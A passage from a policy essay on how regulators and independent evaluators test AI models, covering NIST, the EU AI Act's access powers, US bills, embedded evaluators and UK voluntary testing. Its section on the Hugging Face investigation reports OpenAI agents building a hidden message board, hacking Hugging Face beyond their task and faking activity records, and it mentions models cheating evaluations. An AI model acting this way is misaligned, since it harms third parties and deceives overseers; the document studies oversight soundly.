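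The same test can also produce very different figures for good software. If the software always offers its best guess and a human checks it, the most accurate algorithm misses the right person in about 0.1% of searches of good portraits. But a system that works without human review has to avoid naming innocent people. When NIST allowed false matches in one in 1,000 searches for people who were not in the gallery, the two best algorithms missed between 4% and 7% of the people who were in it. The other ten leading algorithms in that comparison missed more than 10%. A company could truthfully advertise the lower miss rate to a customer who plans to use the software without human review.

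NIST can also look for problems that developers have little reason to publicise. In 2019, it tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images and, according to Whittlestone and Clark, found significant disparities between demographic groups. The programme now has a new name, and Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports new entrants in 2026.

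This is strong evidence that a government agency can test an entire industry's products on secret data for years without seeing the source code. But developers volunteer for these tests, and NIST cannot keep a bad algorithm off the market. It relies on publicity instead, publishing each result with the developer's name.

Language models are also harder to test this way. NIST can run a face recognition program on its own machines, but the largest language models need expensive specialised hardware and usually stay on the developer's servers, so the regulator has to send its secret questions to the company it is testing. Grading is harder too, because two photographs either show the same person or don't, while people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer about explosives is a chemistry lesson or a set of instructions. Test material is also harder to obtain, because someone has to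 write good prompts, whereas police forces produce mugshots in the course of their work.

### When the EU can test a model

The EU has the most detailed legal power of this kind. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 92 allows the office to evaluate such a model on either of two grounds, after consulting a board of national representatives.

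One ground is to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, but only if the information the office has gathered from the developer under Article 91 is insufficient. The other is to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation by sending the office a formal alert, but the office can also start one without an alert.

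To check compliance under Article 92, the Commission has to start with the developer's information, as a drug regulator does, and can test the model only if that information is insufficient. Its power to test for risk is broader, but covers only models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Article 92 therefore does not create a routine examination that every model must pass before release.

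The Commission must state in its request the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This could prevent a dispute over access, but it also gives the developer notice that a test may be coming.

A company that refuses access could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

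### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which leaves much open to dispute. In July 2026 the Commission specified the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*.

When the Commission demands access, its decision must specify the technical means, the model components it wants to reach, the conditions and the time limit. The developer must then provide access without undue delay. It can ask for more time but must give reasons, and the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation.

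The decision can also set minimum standards for latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how many requests it can handle in a given time). Without them, a developer could technically comply while making access too slow for a serious test. Suppose the regulator tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks by giving it 500 tasks of 200 steps each, which requires 100,000 requests. If the developer allows 20 requests a minute, the test takes about three and a half days of continuous running. Latency matters because each step depends on the one before. At one second per response, a single task takes a little over three minutes, but at 20 seconds it takes more than an hour.

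The regulation lists several kinds of access that the Commission may demand:

- use of the model through an API, or through the developer's internal systems
- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running

Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A usage limit that shut the tester out after 1,000 prompts would presumably break that rule, and so might a safety filter that kept the Commission from seeing the underlying model's behavior.

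The Commission can't demand all of this every time, because the access has to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. To check a 2% rate of forbidden answers, it would need an API and probably little else. It could justify asking for the weights if it wanted to find out what the model could do after further training. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, so a developer contesting such a demand in court might begin by arguing that the regulation goes further than the Act.

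The Commission may also require the developer to disable any logging that could record the Commission's use of the model, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could read the secret prompts in its logs. NIST avoids this problem by running face recognition software on its own machines, and the Commission could do the same if it obtained a copy of the weights and had the hardware to run them.

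When a developer shares information in real time through an API, the Commission decides the method and duration of the sharing. It could use this provision to support monitoring after release by having the developer send a steady flow of data about the model.

### From a bad result to a penalty

Suppose the Commission runs its 10,000 prompts and the model gives forbidden answers to 3.5% of them, compared with the 2% the developer reported. The AI Act sets no maximum rate of forbidden answers, so this result would not by itself be an offence. The Commission would have to connect it to a legal duty, for example by showing that the developer supplied incorrect information or failed to deal with a systemic risk.

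Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. A limited number of its outside lawyers and technical experts can see more under strict terms. If the evidence came from a secret test, the more prompts the Commission reveals to defend the fine, the less useful those prompts will be for testing the next model.

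The Commission can act faster in an emergency. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning evidence that establishes a breach unless the developer rebuts it. Unlike FDA, which keeps every new drug off the market until the company has proved its case, the Commission can block a model only after finding grounds to do so.

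### Who would do the testing

The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, use ordinary public procurement, or directly appoint members of the scientific panel.

When judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with developers, including competitors of the company under test, over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, remain independent throughout the appointment, keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security.

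A developer can object that an expert fails these criteria. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection is plainly right, if circumstances change, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

Under these rules, the Commission may often have to choose between an expert who has tested many models and one with no apparent conflict of interest, because much of the experience in testing frontier models belongs to people who have worked for developers or under contract to them. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude such people, since the Commission only has to take their contracts into account.

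### High-risk systems

National authorities have a separate power over high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps a bank decide who gets a loan. Article 74 of the AI Act gives them full access to the developer's documentation and to the datasets used to train, validate and test the system, when they need it to do their job. The developer may have to provide this access remotely, through an API or similar tools.

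Authorities can obtain source code only if they need it to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and if they have already found that tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents were not enough.

Article 74 therefore suits a regulator that wants to re-analyse evidence as well as one that wants to test. With the developer's test data, an authority could check whether a hiring tool that is accurate overall does poorly for older applicants, just as FDA's statisticians look for subgroups in trial data. But authorities will have to wait to enforce the main requirements, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, it postponed them to August 2, 2028.

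### The first information requests

The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes them from the perspective of a lawyer who represents such companies. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them more difficult than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their additional duties.

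Mätzler recalls that the office was very cooperative before August. The requests showed that it now expected companies to know which rules applied to them and to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

Starting with documents makes sense under Article 92, because the office cannot test a model for compliance until it has found the developer's information insufficient. The answers to the August requests could justify testing, but they could also take so long to read that they delay it.

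### Three bills in Congress

Members of the US Congress have proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models, but they differ on who would do the testing.

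The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or even used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits.

The bill's sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on November 19, 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill is still a discussion draft. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace of AI development in 2026, companies could release several generations of models before an evaluator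 arrived.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but independent organisations would do the testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require every such company to have them.

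The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original version in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* records its referral to two House committees. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee these organisations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The government could also issue emergency orders to suspend a model, including one used only inside a company. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues call the Act the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

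In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already proposed direct government testing in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would have created a testing programme in the Department of Energy and required developers to take part if their systems used more than a set amount of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have had to submit their models before putting them on the market.

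### Whether regulators could use these powers

A legal right to inspect a model's weights is of little use to a regulator without staff who know how to test them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed US framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The evaluation would therefore constrain developers only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, makes a similar complaint in its title about the July version of that bill.

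Limited capacity also weakens the threat of a fine. Suppose developers release 50 models a year that the AI Office might want to test, and it has enough staff to examine ten. If it picks them at random and finds half of the breaches in the models it tests, a developer that breaks the rules has a 10% chance of getting caught. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, so the expected fine is at most €60 million. Breaking the rules would be profitable if the company gained more than that from it. If the office could test all 50 models equally well, the expected fine would rise to at most €300 million.

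The real odds should be better than this because the office can concentrate on suspicious models, especially when whistleblowers or the scientific panel point them out. Losing access to the European market would also hurt a company far more than a fine. But the calculation shows why the number and skill of the testers can matter as much as the size of the penalty.

Whittlestone and Clark would answer that governments acquire skill by doing the work. A regulator that waits to start testing until it has enough experts may never attract them. NIST's face recognition programme is encouraging because much of the effort goes into building the test. Once the agency had the photographs, the programming interface and the computers, it could run each new algorithm through the same process and update its report about once a month. A regulator could likewise run each new AI model through the same set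 of prompts to test for well-understood kinds of forbidden answer.

Investigating new dangers takes more judgement. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that researchers have only begun to work out how AI might cause catastrophic harm, and that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Even experienced testers make mistakes. CAISI, for example, discovered models cheating in its own evaluations. Complete access to a model therefore does not solve the problem of unknown harms, which Carpenter and Ezell raised about drug-style review.

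The regulator also has to know that a model exists. *The Closing Window* points out that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing about it. It recommends that governments require developers to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of computing hardware, and that they protect employees who speak out. Companies increasingly use their best models internally before releasing them, so a regulator that waits for a product launch may test a model only after it is in use.

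Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when the regulator is slow. Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, the developer has to wait, so it has a reason to cooperate and to lobby for a well-funded regulator. If the law lets the developer release its model once a deadline passes, the developer benefits when the regulator is delayed or understaffed. Article 92 sets no deadline for the AI Office to finish an evaluation, but a model already on the market can stay there in the meantime unless the Commission orders interim measures.

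## Relying on independent evaluators outside government

A regulator that cannot hire enough testers could leave the testing to private companies and non-profits. The regulator would decide who is qualified, set the standards for their work and read their reports. The United States handles company accounts in roughly this way, with private accountants checking the books under the supervision of an oversight board.

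The main argument for relying on independent evaluators is that skilled testers are scarce. Most of the people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). An independent organisation doesn't have to follow civil service pay scales, and regulators in several countries could rely on the same one.

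Outside evaluators can also start quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, agreed on July 29, 2026 to investigate an incident at OpenAI and began work on site that evening, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The European Commission would have needed a formal decision before it could demand access, but METR could start that quickly only because OpenAI wanted it there.

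Hatheway's main concern is political. In May 2026 the White House was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to plan government vetting of new models, possibly with intelligence agencies overseeing the reviews. Hatheway objected that a group designed with the companies under review would not be independent. He also objected that CAISI already works through voluntary agreements and concentrates on national security. A network of institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computing power and stable funding, could also test for threats to privacy or to the reliability of information. It could continue if a new government lost interest in AI safety, provided its funding did not depend on that government.

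The EU's AI Act and code of practice for general-purpose models give outside evaluators a role in assessing systemic risks, although Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. In July 2026 the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should understand the danger they are testing for and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

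### What an audit would cover

The most complete plan for private auditing is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of model weights or user data, and wider social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

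The audit would cover the whole company, because testing a released chatbot cannot show what a more capable model is doing internally or whether managers ignore warnings from their safety staff. For the developer that reported forbidden answers to 2% of prompts, the auditor would check that figure and might then ask who can switch off the safety filter and who decided that 2% was low enough.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the developer.

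The plan recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An auditor at the recommended levels could therefore catch many errors in the 2% figure, but could not rule out that the developer had forged the logs behind it.

Auditors need more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This can include access to the model's internals, the training process, staff interviews, and records of how the company makes decisions and allocates its computing power. Computing records could be especially useful because they could reveal a large training run that is missing from the safety file, which would need explaining. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read highly sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarize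 material too sensitive even for that.

Each finding would include the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse automatically when those conditions changed. For example, if the developer replaced the model, nobody could still cite last year's audit of the 2%.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving from an auditor to a developer or vice versa. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, would set standards with the government's final approval and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate models. They know the work well, but their employers could gain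 from a rule requiring more evaluations.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for embedded evaluators as a first step towards controlling the pace of AI development, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

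Outside evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident METR investigated, which began much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may come from models a company uses only internally. The dangers may also depend on the controls around a model, including whether the company's monitoring software covers every place the model runs. An evaluator cannot check this by sending prompts through an API.

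The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades* and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They want embedded evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, except to customers' data. They also want evaluators to be able to talk to staff one to one and report directly to the board. In their view, companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose where they disagree. The signatories see embedding as a complement to other outside scrutiny and also want more access for ordinary researchers.

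*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes that embedded evaluators start by assessing the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models (whether they pursue the goals their developers intended). Evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear route for escalating urgent concerns. GovAI also argues that embedding can be safer for the developer because it allows stronger security controls on what evaluators see.

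Apollo Research proposes organising evaluations around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator would try to verify or falsify. Its proposal concerns the danger that a model might covertly work against its developer. For example, if a company claims that a monitor reads everything its internal agents do, an embedded evaluator could list the agents running that week and check whether the monitor had missed any.

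OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on November 16, 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. But he argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a different promise, which it made under the White House Accord.

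The AI Office has not yet decided what it would expect of such arrangements. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, 2026, invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027. The office asks how to judge the qualifications of evaluators whose best work is confidential, and whether a regulator should grade them. It also asks about access to internal-only models, training data and incident records, advance notice of new training methods, and how to settle disputes when an evaluator wants to widen the assessment. Other questions are when a developer may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should say if a redaction affects its conclusions.

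### The Hugging Face investigation

The incident at OpenAI had already raised most of these questions. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other.

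Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and the messages the agents had left for one another in a system for distributing software packages.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw did not let anyone break into the program. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but went ahead.

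The agents also faked records of what they had done in roughly 7% of the transcripts, although all the fakes METR found were small experiments. So even an honest developer could have given a regulator logs that its own models had falsified.

The investigators tested whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 is large enough for this purpose, because if the transcripts covered only 97% of messages, the chance of tracing all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. On their first two visits, the investigators had a narrower set of about 285 transcripts. After they noted the gap in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied the larger set.

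OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The investigators could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They had to request data because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a broad description of the scope and terms. It removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR says the redactions omitted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

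On the same day, OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It attributes the attack partly to training that had rewarded complicated forms of cheating, and partly to the agents' persistence on tasks that appeared impossible. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

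OpenAI's longer technical report describes several missed warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, along with internet access that the rules did not allow. On June 27 responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using such a board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI discovered a serious breach of the package system after an outage on July 4, repaired it and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day the agents had built a new board. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

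The investigators' agreed scope excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word on why tests were still running in July after staff had seen a message board in May, which is probably the first thing a regulator would want to know.

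The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, METR spoke in some depth with nine researchers but could not run the main model, and that model's training was out of scope.

### Who pays

An evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to be lenient. If it earns $2 million a year from one developer and expects the work to last ten years, a damning report that ended the relationship would cost it $20 million. If a regulator collected the same fee from the developer and assigned the work, the developer could not take the money away. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to urgently explore alternatives to payment by the audited company.

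METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used roughly $400,000 in free API credits to analyse the transcripts. Most evaluators could not easily replace a contribution of that size.

Some critics doubt that charitable funding makes evaluators independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk. He also argues that people move between these organisations and the industry. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

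AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, includes a check on employment, but Bak-Coleman (2026) finds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the developer and offers him a job at four times his salary during the evaluation.

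Better rules could deal with much of this. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover recent jobs, and the EU already requires the Commission to consider the past contracts of experts it appoints. Combining public money with donations, as Hatheway suggests, would make evaluators less dependent on any one funder. Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would be harder because skilled testers are scarce.

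Bak-Coleman also warns that a developer can influence an evaluation by controlling access to the next one. The Hugging Face investigation is direct evidence of this pressure. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The open letter asks for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. A legal right of access would protect evaluators better, because a developer could not refuse to readmit them.

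### Who chooses the evaluator

A developer that picks its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Suppose five evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a serious problem, independently of the others. If a developer hired all five in secret and published only the most favourable report, there would be a 67% chance that the published report missed the problem. If all five had to publish, the chance that they all missed it would be 0.03%.

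This supports the open letter's demand for several evaluators, but the second figure is too optimistic because evaluators who share funders, training and methods will tend to miss the same things. To benefit from having several evaluators, a regulator would have to choose organisations that differ from one another.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish between control over an evaluation's design and control over the infrastructure it needs, such as computing power, data and access to models. They examined published documents on twelve African evaluation projects and on three joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes. In these cases, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence.

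In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, for example, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and no document records Kenya running a model, though it may have been able to. The study covers few cases, but the problem also extends beyond poorer countries. Its example of an institution that ran tests designed by others is the EU's AI Office.

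At OpenAI, METR chose its methods of analysis, but OpenAI controlled the models, the data and how fast the investigators could analyse it. OpenAI first limited them to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. Adan and colleagues say a provider's free credits give an evaluator only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. They treat philanthropic grants as resources the evaluator controls, so they are less worried about donors than Bak-Coleman is.

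### Who may publish

Developers have good reasons to check a report before publication, since it might reveal customers' data or an unfixed security flaw. The AI Evaluator Forum accepts redactions that protect such interests, including intellectual property, but wants a time limit on the process. OpenAI's right to redact any non-public information was much broader. For example, OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and METR paraphrased others.

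METR's statement about redactions at the top of its report is a useful safeguard because it lets readers know whether something important is missing, even if they cannot know what. Regulators could go further and insist on seeing the full version. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or a redacted report and give the complete one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

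### Access is not evidence

Even an honest evaluator with full access to a model may fail to find out whether it is safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title and discusses how to get useful results from the access companies have promised.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how difficult that can be. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in their work but could not rule them out.

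Without AI assistance, though, METR could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. An evaluator can reduce the danger of relying on AI agents by checking some of their work by hand, although METR found this difficult, or by using models from different developers. Apollo Research's approach should also help, because an evaluator knows better what to look for when testing a specific claim than when testing the claim that a model is "safe". For example, to test the claim that a monitor covers every internal agent, the evaluator needs a complete list of agents and the monitor's records, and a single unmonitored agent would disprove the claim.

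## Keeping access voluntary and limited

The UK's AISI has no legal right to test anyone's model. Developers give it access voluntarily, and the British government wants to keep it that way. On December 6, 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that if Britain passed a law on frontier AI, it might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also said that no single country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*).

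The Trump administration worries more about slowing an industry that America leads. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), attributes that lead partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

Neither government opposes testing, and each pays for a body that does it. But both want developers to remain free to refuse.

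### The case against compulsion

Governments can get access to models sooner by asking developers for it than by legislating. In late 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, told MPs that the government had secured a "landmark agreement" on testing models before release, according to a UK Parliament transcript. She had no AI bill planned. Within two years AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025). The EU was already drafting its AI Act in 2021, but its power to test general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026.

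Opponents of compulsion can also argue that test methods are too immature for a law to rely on. Suppose developers release 50 models a year, two of which are dangerous, and a compulsory test catches half of the dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. The test would block one dangerous model and about five safe ones, and the other dangerous model would be released after passing a government test. If testing were voluntary, a developer could investigate a false alarm and release the model anyway.

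That is a good argument against making a single test decide whether a model can be sold, but a weaker one against a right of access, because a regulator can have the right to test a model without having to act on every result. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, accept that the infrastructure for compulsory outside assessments may not exist yet. They think governments should start anyway, with the most capable models and the riskiest uses, because poor practices will be harder to change once they are established.

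Reynolds's own argument is about supply. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), British organisations mostly get advanced AI through subscriptions and cloud services from foreign companies, so a rule that applied before release could affect systems in many industries.

It is hard to say how likely companies would be to leave. Suppose a developer makes £600 million a year in profit from British customers. A 30-day delay for testing would cost it about £50 million, while withdrawing would cost it £600 million every year. The company would probably accept the test, or release the model in Britain a month late. It would have reason to leave only if testing endangered something worth more to it than the British market, such as the secrecy of its weights or its relations with the US government. The EU's new powers should eventually show how companies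 respond in a larger market.

Not all companies object to compulsory testing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that CAISI be required to evaluate models before release but have no power to block them. A developer can reasonably prefer a fixed deadline and no veto to open-ended requests from several governments.

### Theft and trade secrets

The security objection is strongest when evaluators want the model's weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safety filters, and the developer cannot get the stolen copy back. Suppose each organisation that holds a copy has a 1% chance of having it stolen each year. The annual risk of a theft is 1% if only the developer has a copy, but about 10.5% if ten outside evaluators have copies too. A government institute may be better protected than a start-up, but it is an obvious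 target for foreign spies.

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, would leave access decisions to developers but require them to follow written rules. Each company would publish a grid of kinds of access (a chat window, an API, further training, a download of the weights) against kinds of user (governments, trusted auditors, researchers, the public). The company would test what the model can do under each kind of access and commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing it.

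Kembery and Reed argue that developers need such rules because current decisions are ad hoc and opaque, and because a company may prefer whatever kind of access brings in more customers, even if it also helps criminals. They also warn that a badly implemented policy could reduce support for legislation without making access any safer.

An evaluator can study a model's internals without holding a copy of the model. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access. The evaluator sends a program to the developer's machines, the program reads the model's activations or trains the model further, and only the results come back. If the developer limits results to one gigabyte a day, smuggling out one terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days.

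Tlaie and Farrell would also use secure enclaves, which are areas of hardware that other software on the machine cannot read, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can infer individual records from them. Evaluators could also sign confidentiality agreements and work on the developer's premises. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. A year later METR worked on site at OpenAI, but could not run the main model.

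These measures protect weights better than ideas. A terabyte of weights is hard to take out of a building, but an evaluator can easily remember a new training method that fits in two sentences. Confidentiality agreements and waiting periods before evaluators join a competitor can reduce this risk but not remove it, so a developer has a fair case for withholding training details that an evaluator doesn't need.

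The objection is much weaker for black-box testing. Kembery and Reed note that researchers have studied how much of a model's weights an outsider can steal by querying it. But developers already sell API access to large numbers of strangers, so giving a regulator an API key to a released model adds almost nothing to the risk. An unreleased model is different because its existence and abilities may be secret.

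### What Executive Order 14409 does

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic withheld it from the public and, according to CNN (2026), let a tightly controlled group of companies use it, which gave them a chance to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The US government adopted a version of this approach on June 2, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

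The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well models can hack. The agencies also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

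The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered and, if it is, can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. An earlier draft provided for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

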